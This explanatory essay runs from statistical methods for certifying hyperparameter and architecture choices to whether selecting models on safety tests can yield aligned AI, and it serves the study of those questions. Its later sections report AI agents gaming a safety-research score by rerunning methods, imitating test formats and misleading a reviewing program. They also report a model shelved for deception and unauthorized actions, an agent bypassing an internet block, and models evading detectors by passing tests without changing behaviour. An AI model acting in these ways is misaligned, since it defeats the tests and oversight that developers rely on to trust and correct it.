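Statisticians have a remedy for the problem of the 20 models, which is to demand stronger evidence as the number of models grows. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain how to apply it to hyperparameters. The method, called learn-then-test, works like this:

1. Set aside calibration data that played no part in training the models or choosing the candidates.
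2. For each candidate, calculate a p-value, which is a bound on how likely a result this good would be if the candidate actually broke the limit.
3. Divide the acceptable risk of a mistake by the number of candidates, and certify each candidate whose p-value is no higher than the result. This is the Bonferroni correction.
4. Choose among the certified candidates by any other criterion, such as accuracy.

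In the bank example, dividing a 5% risk of a mistake equally among the 20 models allows 0.25% for each. A measurement has a 0.25% chance of falling at least 2.81 standard errors below the true value, so the bank should certify a model only if its measured gap is at most 5 − 2.81, or about 2.2 points. If all 20 models have true gaps of 5.5 points, this stricter threshold lowers the chance that any of them passes from 99.9% to 0.9%.

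In step 4, the bank can safely choose the most accurate model in the certified set because, with a probability of at least 95%, every model in the set meets the limit. The errors do not have to be independent, since the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The drawback is that the test rejects many good models. These are the chances of passing in the bank example:

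| True gap | Measured gap at most 5 | Test for a single model (at most 3.4) | Test corrected for 20 models (at most 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 99.9% | 91% | 58% |
| 3 points | 98% | 64% | 21% |
| 4 points | 84% | 26% | 4% |
| 5.5 points | 31% | 2% | 0.05% |

A model with a true gap of 4 points meets the limit, but the corrected test rejects it 96% of the time. With 200 candidates, the threshold would fall further, to a measured gap of about 1.5 points. More data helps much more with the test than without it. Data from four times as many people would raise the threshold for 20 models to 3.6 points, and a model with a true gap of 3 points would then pass 88% of the time instead of 21%.

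The choice of test matters as well. For error rates and other losses between 0 and 1, Farzaneh and Simeone give a simple p-value:

$$p = \exp\left(-2n\,(\alpha - \hat{R})^2\right)$$

where *n* is the number of calibration examples, α is the limit and *R̂* is the measured rate. (If the measured rate is above the limit, *p* is 1.) They demonstrate it on 12 settings of a classifier for pictures of clothing, with a 20% limit on errors, a 20% risk of a mistake and 10,000 calibration images. A setting then passes if its measured error is at most 18.6%. Four of them did, with errors of about 16%. With only 1,000 images, the formula would require 15.5%, so none of the 12 would pass. An exact calculation for counted errors, which they also recommend, would accept measured errors of up to about 17%.

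Farzaneh and Simeone report that over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the setting with the lowest measured error broke the 20% limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test. This comparison is hard to interpret because learn-then-test also chose the setting with the lowest measured error among those that passed, so the two methods should agree unless nothing passes. In the run that the paper shows in detail, the best settings were almost four points under the limit. The proof supports the method better than this experiment does.

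### Testing fewer models, or several limits

Pareto testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, makes the test less strict by first using part of the calibration data to estimate the Pareto front and order the models on that front from most to least likely to meet the limit. It then tests only those models, in that order, on the rest of the data, using the full 5% each time, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad model only if the first bad model in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, so the 5% doesn't have to be divided by the number of models.

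If the bank splits its data in half, the standard error rises to 1.4 points, and a model's measured gap must be no more than about 2.7 points to pass. A model with a true gap of 3 points would pass 41% of the time if it were tested first, up from 21% with the correction for 20 models. But if the models are ordered poorly, testing can stop before it reaches good ones.

A model that must meet several limits has to pass a separate test for each. Using several tests requires no further correction, because a model that breaks a limit can be certified only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit. Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on a program that shares out radio capacity among users, with limits of 10 and 12 ms on the average delay for two classes of user. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen setting broke the second in 83% of runs, and when they tested only the second, it broke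 the first in 87%. Testing both kept both delays within their limits.

A guarantee about an average may not cover what users care about. In the same application, a setting certified for an average delay under 10 ms delivered more than 10% of packets later than that. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore also show how to certify a percentile, for example that at least 90% of packets arrive within 10 ms. The same approach works for any quantity whose upper confidence bound can be calculated, so a developer could use it for a fairness gap.

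All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same population the model will be used on. If a bank calibrates on last year's applicants and a different group of people applies this year, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. If no model passes and the engineers use the results of the failed tests to guide another search, they need new calibration data or a correction for the extra attempts.

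Farzaneh and Simeone apply the method to settings that are adjustable after training, such as a decision threshold. The proof doesn't depend on where the candidates come from, so an engineer could also use the method on a shortlist from an architecture search, provided the search never used the calibration data.

### What a coverage guarantee covers

The filter that Brandimarte and colleagues tested also has a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns which candidates the search can skip. Training is the slow part of their search, so a small neural network first predicts each candidate's reward. The filter adds an offset to this prediction to get an upper bound, and the search trains the candidate only if the bound reaches a chosen threshold. With a prediction of 0.30, an offset of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.35, the bound is 0.34, so the search skips the candidate.

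The search method *MARCO* uses conformal prediction to set an offset for its reward predictions. It compares earlier predictions with the measured rewards and picks an offset large enough to cover, say, 90% of the errors. This works if later candidates resemble earlier ones, but in a search that learns they don't, because the controller keeps changing what it proposes.

Brandimarte and colleagues instead adjust the offset after every candidate that the search trains:

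$$\text{new offset} = \text{old offset} + 0.05 \times (\text{miss} - \delta)$$

Here *miss* is 1 if the reward was above the bound and 0 otherwise, and δ is the share of misses that the user will accept. With δ = 0.1, each miss raises the offset by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so the offset has no net change when one candidate in ten is a miss. Whatever the controller proposes, the share of misses over a whole search differs from δ by the total change in the offset divided by the product of 0.05 and the number of candidates trained. If the offset has changed by 0.2 after 900 candidates, the difference is about 0.4 percentage points.

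On CIFAR-10, the adaptive filter's coverage (the share of rewards at or below the bound) was within 0.2 points of each target tested, which were 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. A filter like *MARCO*'s, which recalculated its offset every 50 candidates, gave 82.8% coverage when the target was 70%. It also skipped the best architecture in every run and ended with an accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 50.5% for the adaptive filter. Across three families of networks, the adaptive filter generally saved 25% to 50% of the training runs with no measured loss in the best accuracy.

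The guarantee covers the average over all the candidates the search trains, not any particular one. It also excludes the skipped candidates, whose rewards the search never measures. To estimate how many good candidates the filter loses, Brandimarte and colleagues replayed the filter on a search that had trained every candidate. With δ = 0.1, about 9% of the skipped CIFAR-10 candidates would have reached the threshold.

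The coverage figure does not show whether the final network meets its hardware limits. A network slightly over the memory budget can still have a high reward and a valid bound on that reward. An engineer would still have to run the network on the chip to find out whether it fits and how fast it is.

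## Whether the same holds for safety criteria in choosing AI models

Developers want language models to be skilled, but also to be honest, stay within their instructions and refuse to help with crimes. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend. A developer who trains several versions of a model can test each one and release only a version that passes, which makes alignment an added criterion in an outer loop.

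Whether this can work is part of an older argument about natural selection. Evolution is also an outer loop. It selects genomes by how many offspring their carriers leave, and each animal's brain then learns during its lifetime. This process selected humans for reproduction, and humans invented contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, take this as a warning that a system trained toward a goal may stop serving it once the system becomes much more capable. A hopeful reply goes like this:

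1. Natural selection rewarded only reproductive success.
2. Developers can select on whatever they choose, including honesty.
3. Searches deliver the criteria that people add to them.
4. People can measure safety well enough to select on it.
5. Developers will keep a safety limit even when it is costly.

The conclusion needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What evolution could not do

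Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the most detailed case that AI developers are in a better position than evolution was. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden and its alignment breaks down. He estimates that a human brain makes about two updates a second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. The brain's learning signals don't include reproductive success, and evolution never corrects an animal during its lifetime for learning the wrong thing.

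Evolution therefore acted only through selection. A developer can also add a criterion to the training loss, as Dushatskiy and colleagues did with fairness, and can stop a training run that goes wrong.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes how much this helps. He thinks a training objective is very unlikely to match human values exactly, even if someone knew how to write them down. He also points out that natural selection has kept acting on human culture. Monastic communities, for example, limited their own size by having few children. This selection shaped culture deeply but did not keep it aimed at reproduction.

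Mowshowitz adds that if humans had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, people would find that reassuring about AI, so the fact that humans don't should worry them at least a little. Pope replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that evolution's two-level structure made this outcome almost certain, whether or not optimization has a general tendency to go wrong in this way. If so, the outcome isn't evidence for or against such a tendency.

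This disagreement is about how likely the human outcome was without a general tendency. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to such a tendency, and that the tendency would have made the outcome certain. After they see the outcome, that probability stays at 50% if the outcome was also certain without the tendency, but rises to 59% if it had only a 70% chance without it. Pope's conclusion depends on that chance being very close to 100%.

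Pope also rejects analogies between programmers and evolution, because the two select learning methods for such different reasons. If he is right, evolution's failure is no evidence that selection by developers will fail, but only evidence from AI can show that it will succeed.

Two of his other observations suggest limits on what an outer loop can do for safety. Developers of the largest models put most of their computing power into one big training run, so they have few finished candidates to choose from. And in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another posting of the same essay, he calls architecture choices "values neutral", unlike data choices. He expects that swapping one optimizer for another would hardly change how nice a language model is. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but if it is right, a search over architectures would produce candidates that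 are about equally honest, and selecting among them would do little to improve honesty. A search for safer models would have to vary the training data or the training method.

### Criteria that nobody lists

Being able to select on any criterion does not help with one that nobody thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when such an omission does harm. In its model, a state of the world *s* has *L* attributes, and people want more of each. *U(s)* measures how good the state is for people, and a state is possible only if *C(s)* ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. An optimizer pushes a score toward its highest possible value. The score is continuous and depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J*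 < *L*, increasing with each of them.

If this process settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise a listed attribute.

An attribute at its floor may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when the result is bad. The condition is that for every level of utility *u*, the set

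$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. This condition holds if and only if the following is true for every *u*, every incomplete score of the kind described, and every unlisted attribute: if that attribute's floor is low enough, optimization drives utility to *u* or below. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. As an attribute grows, each further unit brings less benefit for the room it takes up.

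Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the score counts only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below zero (the starting values are invented):

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
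|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first and then does harm, while the score rises throughout. Adding diversity to the score would raise the final utility to 17.3, but well-being would still fall to zero. If well-being could fall far below zero, the final result could be much worse.

The theorem concerns a fixed score pushed to its limit, but real searches stop long before that and choose only among the candidates available. When Dushatskiy and colleagues selected on accuracy alone, robustness suffered badly and fairness much less, so the harm from omitting a criterion depends on how strongly it competes with the listed ones.

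Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to hold every unlisted attribute constant, which works in theory but requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has named. The second is to revise the score repeatedly. People list the attributes that currently matter most relative to the room they take up, let the optimizer make a small change, and then choose again. Each small step improves utility if the optimizer lowers an unlisted attribute only when it uses the freed room for a listed one. Without that assumption, an optimizer could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

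### Safety in merged models

Model merging is a practical example of the harm that omitting a criterion can do. Developers combine the weights of several trained versions of the same network, often as a weighted average, to bring together their strengths with little or no further training. A search can try different proportions and keep the mixture with the best score.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%, to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell and then leveled off near the base models' scores, at about 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely changed. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the two models, they stayed between 60% and 62%. A search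 that used only WMDP as its safety criterion would have missed the drop in ToxiGen scores.

The paper argues that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. This reasonably answers the worry that merging gives criminals something new. It does not help a company that wants to use the merged model in a product, because merging undoes part of the safety training.

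*AlignMerge* (2025) adds the missing safety criterion by limiting how far the merged model may move from a safety-tuned one. Simple merging sometimes produced answers that would pass a toxicity filter but had drifted from the safety-tuned model's behavior. With the limit, the answers stayed close to that model's without copying its worst faults, such as refusing to discuss protests at all. One of the reported measures is circular evidence because it is the quantity that the method limits. The separate toxicity and refusal scores are better evidence.

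The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can reduce a model's bias by subtracting the weight changes associated with it, but a large subtraction often makes the model less fluent, and a small one may leave the bias in place. The same method can also remove a model's safety training entirely.

### An automated search scored on safety

The most direct evidence on whether a search can deliver alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked.

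For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed methods, trained a small language model with each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results. The outer loop searched over data and training methods, which Pope expects to affect a model's values more than its architecture does.

The score combined three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

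$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half the possible gain. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, which lowers the score when results are uneven. For example, values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. If a model makes no gain on one test, its overall score is zero.

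Safety was the objective of this search and general ability was the limit, the reverse of most searches described earlier. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, because a model could drop from 70% to 65% and still pass if both intervals extended 3 points on each side. Learn-then-test instead rejects a model unless the data show that it meets the limit.

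The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program checked their code before each run. Chen and colleagues then checked the results in three ways:

- **A held-out test.** For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents did not know about.
- **Simulated conversations.** They used Petri, a tool that acts out situations designed to provoke bad behavior, for one, three and five turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every case.
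- **Larger models.** The gains on the held-out test persisted when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The held-out test was used to decide which of the leading methods to try in Petri, so Petri is the more independent check for those methods. A search on a single test did not produce gains that carried over to other tests, which is a reason to score methods on several tests at once.

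The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures they addressed. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten, the agent used training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight, it misled the program that reviewed proposals (some attempts fall into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun. These counts include only the cheating that the monitor caught.

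In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Petri's scores guided this search, Petri was no longer an independent check. However, Chen and colleagues rejected versions that became better at recognizing tests or that refused more harmless requests.

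These results support the claim that a search can find models that meet a safety criterion, at least for failures that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Selecting with a detector, or training against it

A safety test can be used to filter finished models or as part of the training loss. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that filtering with the test is a good idea but training against it is doomed.

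Suppose 20% of the models that a developer trains are misaligned, and a detector flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 40 of the 200 misaligned ones pass, along with 720 of the 800 others. Of the 760 models that pass, 40 are misaligned, or 5.3%.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the detector. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty by making a model aligned, or by changing it just enough that the detector no longer flags it. If only the second happens, and the detector now catches 20% of misaligned models instead of 80%, then 160 of the 200 misaligned models pass. They make up 18.2% of the 880 models that pass, which is hardly better than with no detector.

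In the post's starker example, 90% of models are misaligned and the detector is right 90% of the time. Selecting a model that passes the detector raises the chance that it is aligned from 10% to 50%, while training against the detector probably leaves the chance at 10%. The 50% follows from the setup, but the 10% is a guess about how gradient descent would behave. It assumes that every misaligned model that fails is close to another misaligned model that passes.

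Fairness criteria often worked better in the training loss, as in Sheng and colleagues' experiments. A fairness gap directly measures how a model treats two groups, so reducing it on representative data usually makes that treatment more equal. A misalignment detector gives only indirect evidence of how a model would behave in other situations, and training can change the evidence without changing that behavior.

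*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to strictly separating the two uses. Ordinary training objectives already partly overlap with alignment, so some safety measures are better used in training and others held in reserve. Chen and colleagues' work fits this view, since their agents trained directly for honest or harmless answers and kept the test questions for scoring.

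### When selection repeats

The advantage of selection shrinks when a developer uses the same detector many times. The calculation above treats each model as an independent draw, but models from one company share much of their data and methods. A commenter on the post expects either many alignment ideas to work or almost none.

In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all the developer's models are misaligned and an 80% chance that none are. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is still 5.3%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 31%, because the failure is evidence that all the models are misaligned. If the developer keeps training models until one passes, one eventually will, whether or not they are misaligned, so the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is 20%. The detector then does nothing to reduce the risk, whether or not training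 has weakened it.

An evolutionary search has a further problem, because it builds new candidates from the survivors. Suppose each copy inherits both its parent's alignment and its parent's test result. After the first round, 5.3% of the population is misaligned, and the detector catches none of them. If those models also do slightly better on other tasks and leave 20% more copies per round, their share reaches 19% after eight more rounds. Selection produces about the same result as training against the detector, but more slowly.

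The post acknowledges that real searches use earlier scores to choose what to try next and can overfit to validation data, but it still describes them as much closer to random sampling than to gradient descent. That seems fair when a developer compares five finished models, but less so for a search with thousands of rounds.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the original example, requiring a model to pass two equally good detectors would cut the misaligned share from 5.3% to 1.2%. A second detector that looks for similar signs would help less. No filter helps much if nearly all the candidates are misaligned. If 1% of candidates are aligned and the detector passes aligned models twice as often as misaligned ones, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

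### What a passing score can miss

These calculations require knowing how often a detector misses a misaligned model, which developers rarely know. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches. If the test never raises a false alarm, a 3% failure rate implies that about 3% of cases are real failures when sensitivity is 99%, but 5% when it is 60%. Sensitivity could be much lower still if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and more test questions of the same kind would not reveal this.

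An engineer can measure latency directly by timing the finished network on the phone, but alignment has no equivalent final measurement, because an alignment test is meant to predict behavior in situations that haven't happened yet. Byrnes considers this the main difficulty. Humans have roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago, but their accumulated knowledge has given them options their ancestors never had, such as contraception. He expects future AI systems to build up knowledge on their own in a similar way, and doubts that good behavior measured beforehand would continue afterward.

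A commenter on Byrnes's review is more hopeful, because developers can give a model a far more detailed description of what they want than evolution gave humans. Today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing and sometimes from explicit rules for their behavior. If abilities grow gradually, developers can also correct each generation before they build the next. Byrnes answers that current models can't settle the question because the change he has in mind hasn't happened. The commenter would be surprised if it came without warning. On either view, a good test result supports releasing a model for uses like those in the test, but is weaker evidence about a much more capable successor.

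### Whether developers keep a costly limit

A safety limit works only if the developer still applies it when a valuable model fails. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

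The tests showed a trade-off common in architecture search. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but it also carried on without asking permission. By pausing the release, OpenAI treated obedience as a hard constraint. A weighted sum could have let the gain in persistence offset the loss in obedience, depending on the weights OpenAI chose.

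Keeping the limit had a downside for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI had also stopped training and tool use with its most capable models a few days earlier, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access.

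Anthropic had loosened a limit of its own that February, dropping its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. That exception applies when competition is close, which is also when pausing would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

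OpenAI held back one model after seeing its test results, while Anthropic changed a general rule about future development, so the two cases are not direct opposites. A delay to one release was presumably easier for OpenAI to bear than an open-ended pause would have been for Anthropic. Together the cases suggest that a developer may keep a limit when doing so causes a moderate setback, but they give little reason to expect the same when the setback is very large. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict OpenAI's limit was, because Jain described it only in general terms. According to Mint, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

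Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. If that training rewards the model for passing the tests it failed, passing them later will be weaker evidence of honesty than passing at the first attempt would have been. OpenAI would then need tests that weren't used in the retraining to find out whether the model had become more honest or only better at passing the original tests.
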